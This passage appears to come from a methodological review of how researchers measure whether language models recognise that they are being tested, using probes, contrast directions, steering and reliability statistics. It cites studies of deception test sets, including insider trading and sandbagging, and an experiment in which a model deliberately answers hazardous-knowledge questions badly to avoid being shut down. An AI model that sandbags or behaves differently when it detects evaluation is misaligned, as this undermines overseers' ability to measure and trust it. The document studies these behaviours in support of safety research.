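The baselines don't justify so strong a conclusion. Length and special characters are poor measures of format, and neither would capture the typical wording of an exam question. The researchers also chose the best of 80 layers for each training set by its AUROC on the SAD prompts, which favours layers that did well by luck. The random direction did not get this advantage, because they applied it only at the layer already selected.

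They also built a direction from simple factual statements labeled true or false, with no reference to tests, and it still scored 0.795, which is harder to reconcile with a signal specific to testing. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) likewise reports that a direction built to carry no information about evaluation recovers much of the published scores.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied the main direction to four sets of prompts designed to test for deception:

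| Dataset | Situation | Share classified as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading | An AI trader reports to its boss after using inside information | 100% |
| Sandbagging | A model answers questions while hiding certain abilities | 94.2% |
| Roleplaying | A character has a reason to lie | 80.6% |
| AI Liar | A model has an incentive to lie in a short scenario | 37.0% |

The researchers suggest that such tests look artificial to the model. But their example from the Sandbagging set is a multiple-choice question, so its format alone might explain the result. They noticed that prompts classified as tests were often more structured, and that the probe misclassified some real users' maths questions because they resembled benchmark problems.

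They also tested whether the direction affected behaviour. The model answered 58.6% of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, but only 15.6% when instructed to do badly to avoid being shut down. Adding the contrast direction to the activations recovered less than 5% of this difference, about two percentage points. Telling the model that it was now in deployment recovered 83%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the model did not use the probed representation to underperform here. The instruction had already told it that it was being evaluated, so it did not need to work this out from the prompt.

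### Crossing format with context

Most validation datasets in that study supply only one label. Every prompt from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, counts as real use, for example. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from context by filling in the missing combinations:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
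| **Free-form** | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual | ShareGPT requests |

MMLU and ARC consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K contains maths word problems. ShareGPT is a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. MuTual tests reasoning about dialogue, but Devbunova used only the first line of each conversation.

The median length was 248 characters for the benchmark questions and 113 for the raw ShareGPT requests. To stop a probe from relying on this difference, Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew as many ShareGPT requests from each range as it had benchmark questions. This gave 1,076 prompts of each kind. The MuTual lines remained shorter than the other prompts, and the rewritten requests were slightly longer.

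Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, produced the rewritten requests. It sorted the ShareGPT requests by the kind of reasoning they needed and discarded those that fitted none of the benchmarks. It then turned the rest into multiple-choice questions or maths problems, with instructions to preserve the original task and not mention an evaluation. DeepSeek sometimes filled in the answers too. The standard probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations before these answers were removed, and 94–95% afterwards.

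Devbunova trained logistic-regression probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token of each prompt. The standard probe learned only from benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT requests, the usual comparison in this research. The paired probe learned from all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24:

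| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications matched the format almost perfectly. It classified 94.5% of the real user requests rewritten in benchmark format as evaluations and missed every free-form evaluation prompt. Results at other layers were nearly identical. When the requests were rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark structure, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluations, so formal language doesn't explain the result.

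The 0% for MuTual is weaker evidence against the probe than it appears. An opening line such as a greeting contains little evidence of a test, so a model that understood evaluation perfectly could still treat it as ordinary conversation. Similarly, rewriting a request as an exam question removes much of the evidence that it came from a user.

The standard probe also classified none of the harmful requests in the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluations, while the probe Nguyen and colleagues used flagged most of their deception tests. The studies used different models and prompts, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A probe that depends on benchmark structure could produce both results.

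### Does the paired probe recognise the corpus?

In Devbunova's design, a probe could score 100% by recognising which corpus a prompt came from. Every evaluation prompt came from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual, and every deployment prompt came from ShareGPT, in its original or rewritten form. Devbunova interprets the success of paired training as evidence that the probe learned the concept of evaluation once format no longer predicted the label, but corpus recognition is a simpler explanation that the design doesn't rule out.

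The paired probe's test can't rule this out. Devbunova randomly assigned 80% of the prompts to training and 20% to testing, so the same corpora appeared in both sets. Unless the split kept each request together with its rewritten version, the probe could also have been trained on one and tested on the other. This objection is based on the experiment's design, and no result in the paper shows that the probe used the corpus.

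A linear probe doesn't need a general idea of evaluation to sort four groups of prompts into two pairs. Let *m*[1] to *m*[4] be the groups' mean activations. The probe needs weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

*w*·*m*[*i*] + *b* = *t*[*i*]

where *t*[*i*] is +1 for evaluation and −1 for deployment. There are only four equations and thousands of weights to choose, so a solution exists for any assignment of labels unless the four means happen to lie in one plane. If prompts within each group are similar enough, the probe will classify nearly all of them correctly.

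An easy check is to train a probe on a meaningless grouping of the same data, with benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT requests in one class and MuTual lines and rewritten requests in the other. If the probe learned this grouping as well as the real one, success on the real grouping would be weak evidence that the probe detects evaluation.

Published data show how such a shortcut might work. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran Devbunova's prompts through Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, a small open model, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into features. One feature responds to words such as "Statements" and its Spanish equivalent, while another has no clear meaning. The table gives their average activations and a score that multiplies the "statement" feature by 3 and adds the unclear one:

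| Prompts | "Statement" feature | Unclear feature | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 12.3 | 1.6 | 38.5 |
| MuTual lines | 0.04 | 44.6 | 44.7 |
| ShareGPT requests | 1.0 | 13.8 | 16.8 |
| Rewritten requests | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.8 |

A threshold of 28 classifies all four averages correctly. This works because one feature separates genuine benchmark questions from DeepSeek's imitations and the other separates MuTual from ShareGPT, but neither feature identifies evaluations in general. The threshold would misclassify ShareGPT requests reworded in formal language as evaluations, since they score 49.9.

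The weights in this example were chosen to fit the averages, and individual prompts vary. Devbunova's probe also used a different model. The example therefore shows only that a corpus shortcut is possible.

Devbunova acknowledges that some datasets are proxies and calls the MuTual lines an approximation. She tests only linear probes on one model and doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness. Larger models may depend less on format, as the title of *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) suggests.

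### The test that would decide it

A better test would hold out whole corpora. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this for probes that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to bypass a model's safety training, leaving out one dataset at a time. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test datasets were new. Many of the benchmark's 18 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, and a separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Detecting malicious prompts is a different task from detecting evaluation awareness, so the size of the drop may not carry over.

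Devbunova's data can't support this experiment, because removing ShareGPT would leave no deployment prompts. The experiment needs at least two corpora for each combination of format and context. Deployment requests could come from ShareGPT and WildChat, for example, with a different language model rewriting each set. Researchers would train the probe on one corpus from each combination, test it on the others and then swap the training and test corpora.

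A high score on new corpora in both formats would be good evidence that the probe detects something tests share. A score near 0.5 would suggest that the original result depended on the original corpora, provided that the new free-form tests contain enough evidence for a person to recognise them as tests. Without that evidence, the probe could fail because the tests are unrecognisable.

Another approach is to use matched prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a contrast direction from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a task and match in style, length and topic, but one presents the task as a request for help and the other as a test. Differences between source corpora therefore can't explain the contrast within a pair, although explicit words such as "benchmark" might. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) found a similar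 problem in probes for types of reasoning, and recommends keeping the format uniform and comparing prompts within a dataset.

### Detection across 37 open models

Nayan and colleagues tested whether these patterns hold across 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They first asked the models to classify 500 of the chats collected by Needham and colleagues. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators.

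Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had the largest effect, raising AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of about 0.07. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering made no reliable difference.

The researchers then gave 32 model configurations Devbunova's crossed prompts:

| Model | AUROC on chats | AUROC on crossed prompts |
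|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.675 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 0.667 | 0.541 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.644 | 0.491 |

The highest score was 0.622, from Gemma3-1B-Instruct. This isn't convincing evidence of skill, because models that small were near chance on the chats and the best of 32 scores tends to be somewhat high by luck.

Nayan and colleagues conclude that the other models had mostly been detecting format. Gemma2-9B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did well on genuine benchmark questions but classified nearly all the rewritten requests as tests. The drop in AUROC shows that the models relied on format, but not that this was unreasonable, because a sensible reader would also score about 0.5 on this dataset. Suppose a model rates everything in benchmark format as a likely test and everything in free form as likely real use.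 With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, half the evaluation prompts and half the deployment prompts get the high score, and the rest get the low one. A quarter of the evaluation-deployment pairs are then ranked correctly, a quarter incorrectly, and half are tied, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

Nayan and colleagues also tested whether describing the situation changed how 35 models responded to harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of requests without a description, 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and 13.2% when it mentioned a grader. Since both descriptions lowered compliance, the average effect doesn't look like a response to being tested. A more deceptive framing that presented the request as hypothetical barely changed the average, but raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, Qwen2-7B.

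### Trained probes and contrast directions

Nayan and colleagues report that probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after rewriting had pushed a model's own answers below chance. They take this as evidence that rewriting destroys the answer but not the internal representation. The figure comes from a trained logistic-regression probe on one model, Gemma2-9B-Instruct, and not from the contrast directions that they used across the full set of models:

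| Version of the SAD prompts | Accuracy of the model's answers | AUROC of the trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5% | 0.996 |
| Added instruction to give reasoning in a set format | 51.0% | 0.983 |
| Added statement that the AI is undergoing testing | 42.7% | 0.991 |
| Same statement plus a warning about retraining | 33.8% | 0.991 |

The "rewritten" versions add the same fixed text to every prompt and leave the original wording in place. If the trained probe had learned to recognise where the original prompts came from, it could still rely on clues in that wording. Its stability shows that it is robust to some added text, but not that it would still work after a change of format like Devbunova's.

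Gemma2-9B-Instruct classified more prompts as tests when they included a statement that the AI was undergoing testing. Its accuracy rose by 27.5 percentage points on test prompts and fell by 57 on deployment prompts. The overall drop in accuracy therefore came partly from the model answering according to the added statement, while the labels still recorded where each prompt had come from.

On the same data, a probe based only on the difference between means stayed near chance. The results can differ this much because a trained probe learns to give less weight to noisy coordinates, while a difference-in-means probe ignores noise. Suppose test prompts average 1 higher on a quiet coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.25, and 10 higher on a noisy one with a standard deviation of 50. If the variation is normal and independent, a trained probe can rely on the quiet coordinate and reach an AUROC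 of 0.998. The difference-in-means probe gives the noisy coordinate ten times the weight, because the means there are ten times as far apart, and reaches only 0.56.

The near-chance result doesn't rule out leakage between training and test items, although Nayan and colleagues interpret it as doing so. A trained probe could exploit leaked information that a difference between means would miss.

The contrast directions used across the model families gave weaker results. They were built from separate prompts, following the method of Nguyen and colleagues, and tested on SAD. The best layer's AUROC ranged from 0.595 to 0.860 across models, but the highest-scoring model, Llama3.2-1B-Instruct, averaged only 0.556 across layers. As in the earlier study, choosing the best layer on the test data makes the top scores higher than they would be on new data.

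For ten Gemma models, the added text changed the best scores by less than 0.03 on average. On Devbunova's crossed prompts, the contrast directions also scored 0.63 to 0.75 at their best layers, higher than any model's own answers. This is some evidence for a signal beyond format, since format doesn't predict the label in those data. But the corpus still predicts the label, and the averages across layers were again mostly close to 0.5.

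### Steering with random controls

Steering can test whether a direction affects a model's answers, which a probe's score can't show. Nayan and colleagues steered models by adding contrast directions to their activations. Steering at a single layer changed AUROC on the chats by at most 0.017 in three models. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 4, 9 and 15 together, and compared the results with those from adding random vectors at the same layers and strength.

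The table shows how often the model called a chat an evaluation. The positive direction points towards "evaluation" and the negative one towards "deployment":

| Steering | Evaluation chats | Deployment chats | Gap (percentage points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 67.1% | 11.5 | 0.676 |
| Contrast direction, positive | 85.2% | 82.8% | 2.4 | 0.552 |
| Random vector, positive | 71.0% | 57.5% | 13.5 | 0.685 |
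| Contrast direction, negative | 51.8% | 46.3% | 5.5 | 0.601 |
| Random vector, negative | 84.9% | 78.6% | 6.3 | 0.608 |

The main text's claim that random controls reproduced none of the effects is true only for positive steering. With negative steering, the random vector reduced the gap by 5.3 points, and the contrast direction reduced it by 6.0. A loss of discrimination is therefore poor evidence that the direction represents evaluation, since an arbitrary disturbance can also cause one.

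The change in the overall rate of "evaluation" answers is better evidence. Adding the contrast direction raised this rate and subtracting it lowered the rate, as expected, while the random vector had the opposite effects. On SAD, adding the contrast direction made the model label every deployment prompt an evaluation. But the model is answering direct questions about evaluation in these tasks, so the direction might change its tendency to give a particular answer rather than its view of the situation.

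The effect on harmful requests is harder to explain that way, because those prompts don't ask whether they are tests. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the success rate of 200 harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while the random control lowered it by 2.5. Steering towards "deployment" made the model safer. The intervention did some general damage, lowering GSM8K accuracy from 84.8% to 81.8%, but the opposite effects of steering each way suggest that it does more than add noise. The contrast direction therefore has some influence on this model's behaviour, but the experiment doesn't establish whether the model normally uses it to recognise tests.

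### Weak correlations between measures

If all these methods measured one ability, a model that did well on one would tend to do well on the others. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across 32 to 36 models and found only one significant correlation among 15 pairs. Models that were better at distinguishing tests from real chats tended to change their responses to harmful requests less when the framing changed (rank correlation −0.79). The correlation was nearly as strong after controlling for model size.

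Detection on ordinary chats had no significant correlation with detection on the crossed prompts (−0.18) or with the contrast directions' scores (−0.11). The researchers conclude that evaluation awareness consists of at least three weakly related properties. The data are a good reason not to treat one score as a substitute for another, but they don't show that the underlying abilities are unrelated. Noise weakens correlations:

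observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(*r*₁·*r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the shares of each measure's variation that reflect real differences between models. If both are 0.3, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as only 0.18. Most scores on the crossed prompts were close to chance, so much of their variation could be noise. With about 33 models, a correlation also has to exceed roughly 0.34 to be significant.

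### Format as a sign of a test

A probe may follow format even when the model represents evaluation, since the model may use format to recognise tests. To separate format from recognition, researchers need to know which prompts the model recognises as tests. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to discuss the evaluation in its reasoning. Researchers can then label each prompt by whether the sign appears in the model's answer instead of by the prompt's origin.

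The model produced the sign on 99.7% of MMLU questions but only 5.0% of HarmBench requests, although both are tests. It therefore responded mainly to the format of exam questions. But the rate on MMLU fell to 0.1% when the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation. The format of the questions had not changed, so the model was also using the information in the system prompt.

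Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether probes fitted to the original model could predict the sign from activations just before the model began to reason. Four contrast directions had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four datasets. The best of six trained probes had a median of 0.661. On WildChat, where every prompt comes from the same collection of user conversations, that probe scored 0.794, while a contrast direction built from 16 pairs scored 0.477.

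The WildChat result is evidence that a model can contain a signal for recognition that contrast directions miss. Steering along the same contrast direction still raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. A direction can therefore affect a model's response even when it predicts that response poorly.

The sign is an imperfect label because the training data linked it to particular corpora. For the second stage of training, Donnelly and colleagues kept benchmark prompts that had produced the sign and WildChat prompts that had not. This could have taught the model to associate the sign with benchmark format more strongly than the original model associated that format with being tested. The probes may have done poorly partly because the researchers fitted them before this training changed the model.

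## How the wording of the contrast changes an evaluation-awareness score

Researchers build a contrast direction for evaluation awareness from two sets of prompts, one that suggests a test and one that suggests ordinary use. The method doesn't specify the wording of either set. If changing the wording changes how models rank, a score that appears to describe a model may mostly reflect its response to one researcher's wording. This matters most for claims about model size, which depend on comparing scores between models.

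### Two claims about model size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method of Nguyen and colleagues to 15 open models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They built directions from the same yes-or-no questions about being tested, then tried them on 400 SAD prompts, half from tests and half from real use. Each model's score came from its best layer:

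score = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

A score of 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect. Because of the absolute value, a direction that ranks every real request above every test also scores 0.5. Chaudhary and colleagues found that scores rose with model size along a power law, in which multiplying the size by a fixed factor multiplies the score by a fixed factor. They left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, and cited reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data during training.

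Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, objected that most families in that study had only one or two sizes, which can hide an uneven trend. Manek tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. In the table, a depth of 0 is the start of the network and 1 is the end:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer |
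|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 0.43 |

As model size increases, AUROC rises and then falls in Qwen 2.5 but only falls in Gemma 2. Manek's main claim is that in both families, the best layer moves from late in the smaller models to earlier in the largest. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the context more abstractly, while smaller ones rely on surface cues.

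Singh and Chaudhary make a similar claim in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*. They asked six models to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. In models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons were about formatting or artificial-looking details. Near 12 billion, the share was about 60%, and most of the rest involved recognising a benchmark or inferring the prompt's purpose. The reasons a model states may not be what produced its answer, so these results can't show what a contrast direction detects.

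### One test framing, three trends

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Valentin Noël (2026) measured how much the wording matters. Noël wrote six framings that present a situation as an evaluation, such as a safety exercise or a benchmark, and six that present it as ordinary deployment. He paired each evaluation framing with every deployment framing, which gave 36 pairs. The task text that followed was identical to the byte, so only the framings could make the directions differ.

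The main experiment used four Qwen2.5 models and the same SAD prompts and scoring formula as the earlier studies. The table shows three directions that share one evaluation framing, in which an oversight team monitors the model. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
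| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from a live app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private, everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used only the first framing would have concluded that awareness rises with model size. Under the third, awareness would have appeared to fall with size, but that trend comes entirely from the smallest model. The other three have nearly equal scores. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

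Correlations based on four models can easily vary this much by chance. If every trend were random noise, there would be an 83% chance that all six evaluation framings would produce both positive and negative trends, so that result alone is weak evidence about the effect of wording. Splitting the SAD prompts in half and calculating each pair's trend in each half gives better evidence. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller number of prompts. The trends are therefore mostly reproducible effects of the wording on these four models, though four other models of the same sizes might not show the same trends.

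Noël repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2. The correlations ranged from −0.62 to +0.999 in Qwen3 and from −0.84 to +0.995 in OLMo-2. Most were positive (67% in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2), so the sign is not evenly split in every family. But a study that used one randomly chosen pair would have about a one-in-three chance of finding a negative trend in Qwen3 and a one-in-six chance in OLMo-2.

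The directions also depended on the wording. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and close to 0 for two random ones in a space this large. Directions from the same framing pair but different task texts had a similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different framing pairs had a similarity of 0.37. That is still well above the value for random directions, so the framings share something, which might be the idea of evaluation or just vocabulary common to evaluation framings.

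### Generalizability theory

A change of wording can shift all models' scores by the same amount or shift different models' scores by different amounts. Suppose framing A gives two models scores of 0.10 and 0.20. If framing B gives them 0.20 and 0.30, both scores rise equally and the second model still scores higher. If framing B instead gives them 0.20 and 0.10, the first model now scores higher, and both models average 0.15 across the two framings. Statisticians call the second case an **interaction** between framing and model.

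**Generalizability theory**, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in the 1960s, separates these effects. They developed it for problems such as exam marking, where a student's mark depends partly on the examiner and the question. The analyst names the **object of measurement**, which is what is being compared, such as students or models. The **facets** are the conditions that could reasonably have been different, such as examiners or framings. The analyst then divides the variation in scores among the object, the facets and their interactions, as genomics researchers divide variation between batch effects and biological differences.

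The result is a **generalizability coefficient**, the share of variation in the measured ranking that would carry over to other examiners or framings. It runs from 0 to 1, and 0.80 is a common target. A facet that shifts every score equally doesn't reduce the coefficient, because the ranking stays the same. A stricter version, the dependability coefficient, also counts those shifts as error, so it suits claims about the level of a score.

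*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the method with simulated data in which language models grade 120 pieces of student writing. When one model graded the same work five times with one prompt, its grades agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94, but this agreement can't reveal an error that the model makes every time with that prompt. The coefficient for a single grade was only 0.74 once other models and prompts counted as equally acceptable. Five repetitions raised it to 0.78, while four grades from two models with two prompts each raised it to 0.88.

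In Noël's four-model experiment, stable differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores. Framings that shift all models equally can lower this percentage without affecting the ranking, but the generalizability coefficient, which ignores those shifts, was also low, at 0.018. Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 to 1, was 0.066 across the 36 framing pairs. Simulated experiments of the same shape, with real differences between the models, typically gave a *W* of 0.74.

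### What more prompts and more framings buy

For *k* framing pairs and *n* blocks of 100 SAD prompts, the coefficient is

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *F*/*k* + *I*/*n* + *R*/(*k*·*n*))

where *M* is the variance between models, *F* is the interaction between framing and model, *I* is the interaction between prompt block and model, and *R* is what remains. Adding prompts shrinks *I* and *R* but leaves *F* untouched. Adding framings shrinks *F* and *R*.

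Working backwards from the published coefficients, and setting *M* to 1, gives roughly *F* = 46.6, *I* = 3.4 and *R* = 28. With one framing pair and all 400 prompts, the reliability is 1/(1 + 46.6 + 0.85 + 7) = 0.018. The same calculation for other designs gives:

| Framing pairs | SAD prompts | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.42 |
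| Unlimited | 400 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 0.64 |

Ten times as many prompts make almost no difference when there is only one framing pair. Extra prompts help only once there are many framings, because *F* then no longer dominates. Even with unlimited framings, 400 prompts are not enough to reach 0.80.

These figures assume that each pair uses two new framings. Noël's 36 pairs reuse the same six framings on each side, so they provide less information than 36 pairs of new framings would. The coefficient for the full experiment is 0.257, whereas ignoring the reuse would have given 0.629.

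Noël estimates that a defensible comparison needs about nine framings, assuming that models truly differ as much as Manek's published scores suggest. Those scores span 0.102 across the four Qwen models, while the same models' averages over all 36 pairs span only 0.023. For the assumption to hold, *M* in the formula would have to be at least 20 times as large as measured. The assumption is generous, since Manek's scores come from one wording, which may account for part of their spread. OLMo-2 supports the estimate better, because its models differed more and its measured variances imply that ten framings are enough. An analysis of the Qwen2.5 data that treats the two sides of each pair separately puts the requirement much higher, at 56 evaluation framings.

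A researcher could also study one wording and make no claim about others. *F* then counts as a real difference between models, and the rough values above give a reliability of (1 + 46.6)/(1 + 46.6 + 0.85 + 7) = 0.86. Two research groups using different wordings can therefore each get repeatable results and still disagree, because each measures a stable property of the model and wording combined. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI preferences, and separates differences between models from differences that depend on the measuring instrument.

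All these coefficients are imprecise because they come from small numbers of models. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used six models to calculate one for a combined score from four safety benchmarks. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, which ranges from a useless measure to a very good one. The main Qwen2.5 analysis has only four models, so its coefficient of 0.018 is best read as "low". The exact value doesn't transfer to other model families. A slightly different calculation gave 0.012 for Qwen2.5, 0.067 for Qwen3 and 0.263 for OLMo-2.

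### Choices that papers leave out

Besides the framing, someone reproducing a published score must make other choices that the published description leaves open: which layers to include, whether to count blank tokens, whether to shorten long prompts and how the file marks the end of a line. Noël compared 12 combinations of these choices that all fitted the description. The choice of combination accounted for 27.5% of the variation in scores, more than any other single component. During the project, a change in line endings alone once reversed the sign of a main result.

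*Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, a personal blog post, found another such choice. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to guess between testing and deployment when they built the direction but not when they scored it, while Chaudhary and colleagues gave the instruction both times. The blogger tried all four combinations on Gemma 3 models. Adding the instruction while building the direction lowered the AUROC of the 1-billion-parameter model, but it raised the AUROC of the 4-billion-parameter model and moved that model's best layer from the first to one near the end. An unreported instruction can therefore produce the kind of shift in best layer that Manek attributes to model size.

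### Control tasks

Even a score that is stable across wordings might not measure evaluation awareness. To interpret it, researchers need to know what score the same procedure would produce without any relevant information.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed such a check for trained probes. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the **control task**, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. **Selectivity** is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

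| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the second can memorise almost any tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo represents.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agree that probes need controls but criticise the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task, but not for the task it is meant to match.

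Researchers can also design a control around an input's source. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes on states from different positions in a model's written reasoning. Its "origin control" gives every state from one position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by detecting where the state came from. A second control shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 of the main probes outperformed the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other, and position alone can't explain this difference. The same two controls would suit evaluation-awareness probes, with corpora in place of positions. However, the second would need corpora that contain both labels, and most contain only one.

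### Directions without content

A contrast direction can't memorise the SAD labels, because researchers build it from other prompts. Random SAD labels would therefore miss part of the problem, and Noël randomised the direction instead. Each of the roughly 200 questions supplies a difference between two answers, *a* − *b*, where *a* indicates a test. The control reverses a random selection of these differences before averaging:

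*d* = (1/*N*) Σ *s*[*i*]·(*a*[*i*] − *b*[*i*]), with each *s*[*i*] randomly +1 or −1

*N* is the number of questions. The prompts, layers and scoring stay the same, but the direction no longer points consistently from deployment to test.

Averaged over 200 random draws, these content-free directions reached 70% to 116% of the scores that Manek had published for four Qwen2.5 models. The range covers two ways of presenting the prompt, as a system instruction or as part of the user's message, because Manek's released code contains both and doesn't record which one produced the published results. For the smallest model, the published score of 0.211 looks meaningful compared with the content-free average from one presentation (0.148), but not from the other (0.206). No model's published score was at least two standard deviations above the content-free average with both presentations. For the 7-billion-parameter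 model, the published score of 0.190 was below both averages.

An arbitrary direction can do this well for two reasons. Taking the best of 24 to 36 layers, and ignoring the sign, turns luck into a positive score. The test and deployment prompts also differ in so many ways that most directions separate them slightly. For a random direction, the expected squared separation is about

|*δ*|² / tr(Σ)

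where *δ* is the difference between the two groups' average activations and tr(Σ) is the total variance within groups. The separation is measured in standard deviations. If the ratio is 0.06, a typical random direction is about a quarter of a standard deviation off, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.57. Noël's measurements predicted 0.570 for a single layer, and the observed average was 0.599.

Random reversals rarely balance exactly, so the control keeps some of the real contrast. The scoring formula treats this remainder the same whether it points forwards or backwards. If every question gave an identical difference, almost every "content-free" direction would be the original or its mirror image and would score exactly as well. In practice the differences vary widely, and the difference from a single question has a cosine similarity of only 0.138 with the full direction. A second control,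 which used random vectors unrelated to any prompt, gave similar scores on Manek's data. Leftover content is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result.

A model may have evaluation awareness even if its score doesn't beat the control, because a weak signal could be hard to distinguish from the scores of arbitrary directions. Subtracting the control score doesn't fix the measurement. In a separate analysis of seven models, this raised reliability from 0.123 to 0.484, but two of the four Qwen models then had negative averages, so the corrected score was partly a reliable measure of how far a direction fell short of an arbitrary one. Similarly, the automated graders in Kishore's simulation consistently rewarded longer answers, which made their scores look more reliable.

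### Word counts and the paraphrase claim

Noël also trained a classifier on counts of 725 words in the SAD prompts. It separated tests from real requests with an AUROC of 0.993 on prompts outside its training data, compared with 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. "Choices", "would" and "say" pointed to a test, while "write", "message" and "me" pointed to a real request. The vocabulary differs because the test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are requests from users.

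The two surface baselines that Nguyen and colleagues used, prompt length and special characters, therefore miss nearly all the surface information in the prompts. The word-count classifier can't be compared fairly with their contrast direction, because it learns from SAD labels and the direction doesn't. But it shows that a direction could score 0.816 by detecting wording or topic.

The comparison with word counts is fairer for the probe that Nayan and colleagues trained on Gemma2-9B-Instruct, because that probe also learned from SAD labels. Its AUROC was 0.996, almost the same as that of the word counts. Nayan and colleagues inferred from the probe's success on rewritten prompts that the model represents context internally.

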